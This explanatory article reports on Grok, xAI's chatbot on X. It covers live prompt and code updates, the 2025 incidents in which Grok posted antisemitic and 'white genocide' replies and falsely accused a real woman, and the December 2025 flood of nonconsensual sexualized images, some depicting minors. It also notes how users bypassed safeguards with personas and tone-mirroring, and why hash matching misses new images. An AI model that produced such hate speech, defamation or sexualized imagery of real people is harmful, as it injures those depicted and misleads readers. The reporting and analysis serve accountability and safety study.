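# Chatbots on Live Social Platforms: Speed of Updates and Safety Guardrails

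## What is a chatbot on a social platform, and how is it changed while live?

A social-platform chatbot is a program that people can talk to inside an app they already use for posting and messaging. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most of these chatbots answer in a private window, but a few reply publicly under other people's posts. The best known of these is Grok, which xAI develops for X (formerly Twitter). SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, and the company is now called SpaceXAI, though most of the literature still uses the older name. The first Grok model came out in November 2023. Grok began answering in X threads in March 2025, and that August xAI opened the feature to all X users, with tighter limits for non-paying users.

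Developers can update a chatbot on a social platform while people are using it, sometimes within minutes. An update is any change to the model, its written instructions, the surrounding code or the functions available to it. Several updates to Grok, and one to OpenAI's GPT-4o, went wrong and made the news, and critics concluded that developers change live chatbots too fast and test them too little. How fair this criticism is depends a good deal on which part changed.

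### From a tag to a published reply

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street, and a user replies, "@grok is this real?" The tag alerts the bot's software, but the bot doesn't always answer. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it from August to November 2025.

The software first gathers the thread context, meaning the earlier posts in the public conversation that the chatbot reads before it replies. Without the flood photograph, "is this real?" has no meaning. A search may follow. According to X's help page, Grok can decide for itself whether to search public X posts and the web, and the results exclude posts from protected accounts. The model can therefore read text by people outside the thread, including text about itself. In July 2025 xAI explained, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison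 reproduced on his weblog, that Grok 4 had no surname to give when users asked for one, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about its own earlier misbehaviour. The Grok 4 instructions reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025) include a rule to reject inappropriate earlier Grok output that turns up in search results.

Those instructions are the system prompt, which the developer writes and the model reads before each request. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), an analysis of system prompts from four community collections, found mostly operational text about how to use tools, how to format answers, and what the product can do. Safety and refusal rules took up a smaller share. The Grok 4 prompt fits this pattern, with many lines about subscription plans.

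xAI publishes prompts for the bot on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as template files with gaps that software fills when a request arrives. These files are an unreliable guide to what the model actually reads. Willison noticed in July 2025 that a line xAI had just blamed for a failure appeared nowhere in the published history. In September 2026 the list of repositories that SpaceXAI maintains showed the prompt files as last updated in November 2025. Perhaps nobody had edited the live prompt for ten months, or perhaps nobody had published the edits; an outsider cannot tell which.

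The code now joins the pieces into one long text, and the model writes a reply a word or a fragment of a word at a time. A filter may check the reply before it goes out. In July 2025, CBS News quoted xAI as saying that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which implies some check between the model and the public post. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2026) lists three layers of safeguards (safety training, system prompts and filters). The filters it describes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and cyberattacks, so it is unclear how xAI screens ordinary replies for hate speech. All three layers are guardrails, which are measures that stop a chatbot from producing or publishing harmful output. Limits on who may use a function are also guardrails.

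Finally, the reply appears under the user's post. The median wait was 59 seconds in the fact-checking requests that *Fact-check?* (2026) examined. Mei and colleagues counted an average of 13,088 replies an hour, or between three and four a second, which is too fast for anyone at xAI to read them first. Volunteers on X write explanatory notes on misleading posts, but these corrections come much later. When a post that users had asked Grok about did receive a note, the median note arrived 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

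### What the developer can change, and how fast

A little notation shows why some updates take effect at once. Write the reply as $y$, and treat it as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim P_\theta(\,y \mid s, c, r, u\,)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $c$ the thread context, $r$ the search results and $u$ the user's request. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Answering a request does not change $\theta$. The software assembles everything to the right of the bar anew for each request, so if a developer replaces $s$ at noon, requests after noon use the new text without any retraining. Changes to the surrounding code also take effect immediately, because that code determines what goes into $s$, $c$ and $r$. A code change can add instructions to every request without changing the published prompt file.

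Changing $\theta$ is slower because developers have to collect examples of the behaviour they want, run the training, test the result and load the new weights onto the servers. Companies rarely publish how long any of this takes, so the times below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on ordinary software practice.

| Part | What a change involves | Usual time to reach users |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Edit a text and deploy it | Minutes |
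| Surrounding code | Edit the program and redeploy it | Minutes to hours |
| Functions and access limits | Switch a setting | Minutes |
| Filter | Adjust a word list or threshold, or retrain a classifier | Minutes, or days to weeks |
| Model | Train further, test, load new weights | Days to months |

xAI's handling of one problem in July 2025 shows the two speeds side by side. Grok 4 had been looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The company edited the system prompt straight away, and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. The dated edits that *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces, from the prompt behind X's "Ask Grok" function, show changes on 12 July and again on 15 July. An edit needs very few people, either. In May 2025, according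 to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said that someone had modified the live bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning and had bypassed the company's review.

A prompt edit is easy to make but can have a large effect, because the model reads the new text with every request, including requests unrelated to the reason for the edit. The same weights can give quite different answers when the text around the request differs. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports an example from Grok's website, not from X. In October 2025, Grok 4 was given a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and its answers were scored, with higher scores meaning more validation. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, the mean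 was 24.8 both times. The paper attributes the shift to a change xAI made to the website's configuration without announcing it. This is an inference from outside the company, and a change in search results might explain part of the shift, but the steady API scores make a new model an unlikely cause.

xAI's stated test procedure takes account of this. In a July 2025 statement that the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company said that it tests a new model on its own first. It then connects the model to @grok, with the bot's own system prompt and tools, and tests the whole assembly against the kinds of people who use X. The second step matters because the first one, however thorough, tests a system that nobody on X will ever meet.

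### Public threads and private chats

Most chatbots on social platforms still answer users in private. Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into Instagram and WhatsApp, and *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses Instagram as its example of the usual deployment, a private exchange between a user and the assistant. Snap introduced its chatbot, My AI, in 2023 as a contact in Snapchat's chat list, and users can also bring it into group conversations with friends. A bad answer in either company's apps reaches one person or a small group, and spreads further only if someone takes a screenshot.

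Users' exchanges with Grok on X are public, so researchers can study them. Bobek and colleagues drew a random sample of Grok's replies between 7 March and 28 May 2025, querying X's data service minute by minute to get around its cap on results. For each reply, they retrieved the post that prompted it and, where there was one, the post the user was asking about. After removing incomplete pairs and other bots, they had 169,137 prompt-reply pairs. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose, and two research assistants labelled 500 of the pairs as a check. Agreement was decent, with a balanced accuracy of 0.767. Requests for information made up 36.6% of the prompts, and requests to verify a claim made up another 17.8%.

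They found that 79.8% of the prompts were replies in existing threads. In a private chat, the user writes nearly everything the model reads, apart from the system prompt and any search results. In a thread, other people have written part of it, possibly without meaning to address a chatbot, or possibly to influence one. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text planted to hijack a model's behaviour, and xAI's 2026 framework lists it among the attacks the company works to resist. Ordinary hostile posts can also affect a model's behaviour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts that after a faulty update in July 2025, Grok adopted the extremism of earlier posts in its threads.

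An audience also changes what people ask for. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 threads involving Grok and found users calling on it as a judge in political quarrels. Mei and colleagues saw the same thing, along with users who wanted Grok on their side of an argument and users who argued with Grok itself. When the bot gets something wrong in such a quarrel, the error may concern a third person who asked for nothing and may not know that the reply exists. Bobek and colleagues classed only 0.4% of prompts as harassment, one of their examples being a request to make the person in a picture bald and obese. But the volume is enormous. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts prompting Grok in the last seven days of August 2025, and 0.4% of that would be about 28,000 in a week. (The share and the total come from different months, and that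 week was unusually busy, so only the order of magnitude means anything.)

Users can also learn from one another how to make the bot fail. On X, a phrase that defeats the bot's guardrails appears in the same thread as the result, so other users can copy it, whereas someone who finds such a phrase for a private chatbot has to tell people about it. The methods are simple. Migliarini and colleagues found that users got past Grok's safety training by giving it a persona or getting it to mirror their tone. A group can coordinate these attempts, but they can also spread by imitation without an organiser.

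The same openness helps the developer notice failures, which may stay hidden for weeks in a private chat. In its risk management framework, xAI (2025) cited its monitoring of Grok's public interactions on X as an example of evaluation in real-world conditions. However, people in the thread see a failure before the developer does.

### How far the replies travel

Most of Grok's replies reach few people. The median reply in *Asking Grok* was displayed 44 times on X and got no likes, reposts or answers. The typical user tagged Grok about five hours into a conversation, usually well down the thread, when most readers had already left. Mei and colleagues found that replies had a median of 20 views 48 hours after posting.

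Their mean, however, was 147 views, about seven times the median, so a small share of replies gets most of the attention. For example, if 99 of 100 replies got 20 views each, the last would need 12,720 to bring the mean to 147. This skew is unsurprising because the posts that started these conversations had a median of 39,304 views, so a reply that rises to the top of a popular thread can reach a large audience. View counts also miss screenshots shared elsewhere.

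Averages in this area depend heavily on how researchers sampled. Grok's replies in the *@GROKSET* collection averaged 38.8 likes each, about fifty times the 0.78 average in Mei and colleagues' sample. The most likely reason is that Migliarini and colleagues gathered whole threads, with a method that probably favoured popular ones, while Mei and colleagues sampled replies hour by hour. Deletion skews the results in the other direction, because platforms are most likely to remove the worst replies. Bobek and colleagues had to drop every pair in which a post had disappeared.

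The audience of the median reply is a poor guide to the risk of updating the bot. A bad system prompt affects every reply from the moment it goes live. If one reply in a thousand reaches a large audience, then at 13,088 replies an hour, about thirteen will do so in the first hour.

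## How did changes to Grok's instructions go wrong in 2025?

Three times in 2025, a change to the instructions Grok receives before each request led to replies that xAI later disowned. In February and May, the company blamed unapproved edits to the system prompt. In July, after Grok publicly praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update that restored old instructions. Outsiders could check very little of this, and the July explanation doesn't fit all of the evidence.

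### February and May: edits without approval

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts how users soon asked it who spread the most misinformation, and then asked to see its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said this showed that "the system is working as it should", because Grok would show its prompt to anyone who asked. Users did find the edit quickly because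 they could see the prompt, but only after it was live, and neither Nolan nor Czopek mentions any new check on such edits.

Removing the line did not bring the old answers back. In tests that April, Grok still did not name Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may also have been using further training or some other control not visible in the prompt.

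The second edit came in the early hours of 14 May. Users asked the bot about a baseball pitcher's pay or a picture of a dog, and got paragraphs about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had helped to spread. When they complained, the bot apologised and then brought up the claim again. Aric Toler of the New York Times first documented the pattern. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, while xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

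xAI then announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Associated Press, in a report that Newsday (2025) carried, attributed the change to an employee. The company published neither the person's name nor the text of the edit. Grok itself told users that its prompt required it to accept "white genocide" as real and to bring this into unrelated answers. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* rightly warns that a chatbot is an unreliable witness to its own prompt, but an instruction of that kind would explain the baseball replies.

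The next day, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same edit, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified the matter. If the edit was the cause, it most likely included a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, which the model then applied to the Holocaust, a subject the instruction's writer may never have considered.

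This time xAI promised three safeguards:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on "every prompt change", in the words that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces.
- It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". The May edit had bypassed the existing review.
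- It would set up a team to watch Grok day and night for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### July: sixteen hours with old instructions

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In June he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. The order of events in July matters for deciding what went wrong, so the table lists them in Pacific time.

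| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 5–6 July | Grok blames "Jewish executives" for subversive themes in films |
| 6 or 7 July | xAI adds a line about "politically incorrect" claims to the published prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update appends old instructions to the prompt |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bad replies |
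| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
| Friday 11 July, late evening | xAI publishes its explanation |

The worst posts came on the Tuesday. In one widely viewed thread, Grok claimed that a woman in a video screenshot was an X user named Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appeared to be the same video back to 2021, four years before the floods, and found no sign that the account belonged to the woman in it. Grok also commented on the surname with a remark that antisemites use as code, and when users asked what it meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. Another user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second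 Holocaust.

xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) blames a change to an upstream "code path", part of the software that assembles what the model reads. Some retired instructions were still in that code, and the update unexpectedly switched them on. The model's weights had not changed, and no other Grok service was affected, according to the company. xAI did not identify who had made the change, or accuse anyone of breaking its rules.

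The update added eleven instructions to the prompt. Most were routine, such as replying in the language of the post, not giving links, and not promising to take actions for users. Others set Grok's attitude. One described it as "maximally based", internet slang for outspoken and unapologetic, and another told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

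### How xAI looked for the lines responsible

To find out which of the eleven mattered, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers take away one part of a system and see whether the behaviour changes. The simplest version removes one line at a time. Let $A$ be the full set of appended lines, and $h(A)$ the share of test threads in which the model writes a hateful reply when it reads all of them. The effect of line $i$ is then

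$$\Delta_i = h(A) - h(A \setminus \{i\})$$

where $A \setminus \{i\}$ means the same set without line $i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 test threads produce a hateful reply when all eleven lines are present. If the figure falls to 5 without the line about tone and to 39 without the line about language, the engineers know where to look.

Removing one line at a time can miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. Engineers can address this by removing lines in groups or adding them one at a time to a clean prompt. Eleven lines allow only 2,048 combinations, so a computer could test them all on a small set of threads. xAI published no figures and did not explain whether it removed lines singly or in groups, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

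xAI blamed three of Grok's instructions. One was to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

The second line, which told Grok to reflect the tone of earlier posts, is probably harmless in an ordinary thread, where a user who jokes gets a joke back. But when the earlier posts are hateful, following it means writing something hateful. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so at the next user's request the model has to match the tone of both the original posts and its own reply. xAI described the result as reinforcing "any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. The other two lines removed reasons to stop, since one made offence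 acceptable and the other made a refusal seem dull.

Musk posted on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation fits the threads in which neo-Nazis encouraged Grok, but it fits less well with the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, came without any prompting.

### Old code or new prompt?

Before xAI gave its explanation, outside observers had blamed different instructions. On the weekend of 5–6 July or the following Monday, the company had added two lines to Grok's published prompt. They told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that educates people about AI's capabilities and dangers, said these edits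 explained the bot's turn to the right. After the Hitler posts, Willison called the same lines his "best guess" for the cause, and later added a note that xAI blamed other lines.

The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the flood of antisemitic posts began after the Monday night update and not straight after the prompt edit. *Who Controls the Conversation?* reproduces edits showing that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, then added a very similar one on 12 July. As far as the later coverage shows, the bot did not go back to praising Hitler. This also supports xAI's explanation, but only moderately, since by then the company had rewritten the code, taken steps to block hate speech and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4.

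The Hollywood reply is harder to explain because it came at least a day before the code update that xAI blames, and perhaps before the published prompt edit too. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) dates the start of that exchange to the Saturday, and The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* cites a report about it from the Sunday. eWeek pointed out that as recently as June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic. The improvement that Musk announced on 4 July is an obvious candidate for the cause, but one reply cannot show this, because a language model can give different answers on different days even if nothing has been changed.

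Another criticism applies whichever lines were to blame. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so if one could do that to Grok, xAI had been lax about the model itself. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, made a similar point in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He said he would have trained the model against hateful output and run a separate hate-speech detector over its replies. He compared relying on a line in the prompt to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

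Messing also thought that a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted line. He said this before xAI had disclosed the other eleven lines, and that part of his argument now looks weaker. His point about the detector still holds. On the evening of 8 July, xAI announced that it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it, which suggests that no effective filter had been in place that morning. Most plausibly, xAI correctly identified the trigger for Tuesday's flood of posts, and the eleven lines did so much damage because the model was permissive and had no working filter.

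### Did anyone test the change, and could the May promises have stopped it?

xAI's July statement describes its pre-release tests at some length, but not whether this change went through them. The company wrote that it tests "changes to @grok" before release, yet the steps it then described all begin with a new model. The 7 July update involved no new model. The engineers may have skipped the tests because the change looked like routine code maintenance. Or they may have run them and seen nothing wrong, perhaps because the test threads were too polite. The first would be a failure of procedure and the second a failure of the tests, and they call for different remedies. xAI said that it had since added "pre-release processes", which is too vague to show which one it was fixing. More usefully, it re-created the threads that had set Grok off and tested the repaired bot on them.

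Of the safeguards promised in May, review of prompt edits was aimed most directly at prevention. But nobody edited the prompt file on 7 July, so a reviewer checking only that file would have found no change. Catching the change required reading the full text that reached the model. Review also works best against employees who act alone, as in February and May. *Who Controls the Conversation?* calls the July change "unauthorized" as well, but xAI used that word for the May edit. The lines published that weekend fit what Musk had been demanding in public, so a reviewer inside the company would have had little reason to block them.

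Constant monitoring could have shortened the incident but could not have prevented it. xAI wrote that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. Even if it noticed them just before noon, more than three hours passed before it switched the bot off. In its first public statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI described action taken "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X users for helping it spot problems. That sounds more like a response to complaints than to a monitoring team's findings, though both could have played a part.

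Publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub had mixed results. Outsiders could read and criticise the weekend's edits, and Fortune published Hansen's comments more than seven hours before the shutdown. However, the appended instructions came from code the public could not see. After noticing the gap in the published history, Willison urged the company to update the repository automatically instead of by hand. Partial publication also misled people about the cause, including Willison, who first blamed the lines he could read.

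### The Grok 4 fixes

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, about a day after it had disabled the bot. The new model soon had two problems of its own, the habit of looking up Musk's opinions and the surname that it took from a meme. Users could watch the first one happen. Asked about the war in Gaza, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Hamas". The visible reasoning stated that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. xAI had not published a system card, the technical document in which developers usually describe a new model and its tests.

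The company responded to both problems by changing Grok's instructions. For contested questions, it told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. For questions about Grok itself, it said that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. Soon afterwards someone added the words "even when asked", presumably because users had got around the rule by asking for a search. The surname problem also shows that an incident can keep causing errors after the original fault is fixed. xAI had deleted the old instructions, but people's posts about "MechaHitler" were still online, where the next model could find them.

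Oddly, xAI's 15 July edit, which added the "independent analysis" rule, also deleted an instruction never to "parrot the crap from context". That instruction was a crude but direct guardrail against the mirroring that xAI had just blamed for the bot's failures in July. xAI may have covered the point elsewhere in the prompt or the code.

### How far one edit moves the answers

The best measurement of these edits comes from the New York Times. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API with the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Because only the prompt changed, differences between the answers come from the prompt or from chance. According to WBUR (2025), the Times examined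 thousands of answers, which helps to rule out chance.

Some changes to the prompt shifted Grok's answers a lot. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". In another case, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his.

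By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI probably didn't intend the leftward shift, but an instruction written for one effect can have others that an editor can't predict by reading it. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions, so much of the slant came from the prompts rather than the model's weights.

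The study is limited evidence about what happened in July. It measured political slant rather than hate speech, and it used survey questions without the hostile threads where Grok's worst replies appeared. The old instructions were also missing from the published history, so a reconstruction based on that history would omit them.

Outsiders may be able to detect some edits without seeing the prompt. *Don't Change My View* tested an auditing method on xAI's published Grok 4 prompt and on a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The paper had first tried the method on short artificial prompts, and the results suggest that it also works on a long commercial one. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from a single edit that the researchers designed to introduce a bias. Developers could run such comparisons before every change, but *Who Controls the Conversation?*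 notes that they rarely report any systematic evaluation of their system prompts.

An audit can miss a change in a chatbot's answers if it counts refusals as neutral. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 that July with the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up that pressed it for a view. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers differed too. When the researchers scored each refusal as a neutral answer, the average did not show the change. They saw it only when they looked separately at the answers that took a side.

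## What happened when Grok's image editing opened to all X users?

In late December 2025, X added a button that let any user edit any picture on the platform with Grok. Within about two weeks, Grok's public account had posted millions of sexualised images. Many came from photographs of real women, and some depicted children. The companies launched the function on purpose and it mostly did what users asked, so stray code or an unapproved edit does not explain this incident.

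### From launch to flood

Reports disagree about the launch date. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives 29 December, but posts collected by Creative Bloq show users complaining about the image-editing button on 24 December. Some were already warning others not to upload photographs of real people. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how Musk invited everyone to try the button on 25 December, with a video in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple. By 26 December, the button had spread from the app to the web, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025).

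The number of images Grok posted surged several days after image editing opened to all X users. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted these images using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder. They found 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, about fourteen times as many. The Times dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

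The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) puts the start at 29 December. The two dates are compatible. The Center, a British nonprofit that studies online hate, counted 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. Subtracting the Times total leaves somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 for the first two days, which is well above the earlier rate and far below the later one. (Both totals are rounded, so this is rough.)

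The button had been live for about five days before use climbed, so it doesn't explain the surge by itself. Publicity from the platform's owner and users copying requests they saw in public threads probably explain much of the rest. Users could also get an edit by tagging Grok under a picture, and none of the published counts shows how many requests came through the button.

### What the design combined

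People could always download a stranger's photo and alter it elsewhere, as 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) pointed out. On X, they no longer had to download it first, because Grok could take the photo from the post above the request, just as it takes text from the thread. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. When the mention was a reply, the person tagging Grok was someone other than the original poster 97.5% of the time. That figure includes ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image.

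X let users edit photographs without asking permission from the people in them. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), it offered no way to opt out and sent no notification when someone made an edit. Software can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, so a developer has to rely on a proxy. The developer could let people edit only pictures they had posted themselves, ask the poster first, or refuse any edit that undresses a real person. The first two are imperfect because the poster is often not the person pictured. X launched without the first two, and the results show that the third was missing or very weak.

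Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the function was also free, with daily limits. Finally, Grok posted the results itself as public replies, often under the original photograph, where the pictured person's friends and followers were likely to see them. With a private editing tool, someone who makes a degrading picture still has to decide to post it and find an audience.

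Bouchaud documented a thread in which a girl who appeared to be a teenager posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for a harmless edit. Other users replied with requests to sexualise or demean her, and Grok complied.

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier "nudifying tools" never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. The available comparisons are loose but support him. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts from 5–6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. Other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour between them, according to TechSpot.

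### Why matching known images could not catch new ones

Large platforms, X among them, look for child sexual abuse material mainly by comparing pictures with a list of images that investigators have already identified. The software doesn't store the images themselves. It reduces each one to a hash, a short string of digits computed from the picture's visual pattern, and checks a new upload $x$ against the list $H$. It flags the upload if

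$$\min_{h \in H} d\big(f(x),\, h\big) \le \tau$$

Here $f(x)$ is the hash of the upload, $d$ measures how much two hashes differ, and $\tau$ is a small tolerance that lets the system recognise a known image after someone has resized or compressed it.

A newly generated picture has no counterpart in $H$. If a user alters an innocent family photo, the original isn't on the list because it was harmless, and the altered version isn't there because it has only just been made. Raising $\tau$ doesn't solve this, because the hash records the picture's arrangement of light and dark rather than what it depicts. A looser tolerance starts to flag unrelated pictures and doesn't make the system better at recognising abuse.

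Even an edited version of a listed image can go undetected if the edit changes enough of the picture. In *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos of her*, Robins-Early (2026) reports a survivor's allegation that Grok made new illegal images from photographs of her. Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok produced. If the allegation is true, a matching system might recognise the old photographs and still miss the new images. Once moderators find a new image, they can add it to the list to block later copies, but the next request to the bot produces a different picture with a different hash.

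Detecting new material requires a classifier, a model that judges what a picture shows. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of altered images on the forum 4chan, used three in sequence. The first kept only sexually explicit images, the second looked for fully synthetic ones, and the third looked for real photographs with only parts of the body altered. Classifiers make mistakes, and for child protection they must also estimate age, which is hard with teenagers. But they can check an image before the bot posts it. If X ran a classifier on Grok's images in December, it let a great deal through.

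There is also a legal gap, because the lists contain illegal images, but a picture of a child in a swimsuit may be sexualised without meeting a country's definition of abuse material. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found Grok was still generating banned content that September.

### Three counts

Three groups measured the flood independently, over different days and with different definitions.

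| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December–8 January | 31 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images posted in that time | 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million | No total given |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1–7 January | 20,000, collected without filtering by content |
| What counted | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar; or sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini |
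| Result | 65%, or about 3 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 53% |

Part of the gap between the two results comes from how the images were counted. The Center counted men, women and children, while the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. The Times used one model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then had people check a selection. An image had to pass both models, so a miss by either lowered the total.

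The three estimates are similar when restricted to images of women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women, which reduces the 53% figure to 43%. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's estimated three million images showed women, a little over 40% of everything Grok posted in those eleven days. The Times found much the same proportion, 41%, using other data. This agreement matters because a reader might suspect the Center of exaggerating, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. (A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.)

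All the images that the Times classified date from within the Center's period, so the match between the Times's and the Center's counts means more than the match with Bouchaud's. His sample comes mostly from the days before the flood, and he warns against generalising beyond the data, so it can't be used to estimate the total. It does show that the sexualised share was already high when the volume was still low, so the flood seems to have multiplied an existing use of the bot.

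### How 12,995 images became three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 12,995 sexualised images among the 20,000 it sampled. To estimate the total $T$, it multiplied the share in the sample by the number of images Grok posted:

$$\hat{T} = N \cdot \frac{k}{n} = 4{,}620{,}000 \times \frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

Here $N$ is the number of images posted, $n$ the sample size and $k$ the number of sexualised images in the sample. The Center rounds $N$ to 4.6 million, but its published estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images implies about 4.62 million. Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images posted on X. Scaling up the 101 sampled images that appeared to depict children in the same way gives the estimate of 23,338.

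Another random sample would have given slightly different numbers. Statisticians measure this sampling error with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true figure. As a fraction of the estimate, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - k/n}{k}}$$

The two estimates differ so much in precision because $k$ is in the denominator. The formula gives 0.5% for 12,995 images and 9.9% for 101. Doubling these gives the usual 95% margins, roughly 1% and 20%, so the first estimate ranges from 2.97 to 3.03 million and the second from about 19,000 to 28,000. Ten more images of children in the sample would have raised the second estimate by 2,300. Halving its error would have required a sample four times as large.

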